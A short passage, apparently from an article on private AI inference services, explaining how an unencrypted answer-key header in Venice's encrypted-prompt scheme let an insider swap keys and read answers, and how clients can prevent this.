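Some services encrypt each prompt directly to a public key in the report, so its secrecy doesn't rely on TLS. An intermediary can then carry or redirect the message but can't read it. Venice, the reseller of private inference, used this kind of end-to-end encryption, but it did not protect the answers properly.

The weak point was the unencrypted header that Miller describes, which passed through Venice's own server and contained the user's key for encrypting the answer. An insider could have substituted another key, read the answer, and hidden the theft by encrypting the answer again with the user's key before passing it on. The user would have received a normal answer, and the attestation report would still have been valid. The answer alone can reveal a lot, for example when a user asks for a summary of a confidential contract.

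The report authenticates only the server's key. If the client sends a key for encrypting the answer, an intermediary could replace it with its own and read the answer. The client can prevent this by putting the key inside the encrypted prompt, where an intermediary cannot change it. It can also derive the keys for both directions from one shared secret, so that it doesn't have to send a separate key for the answer.
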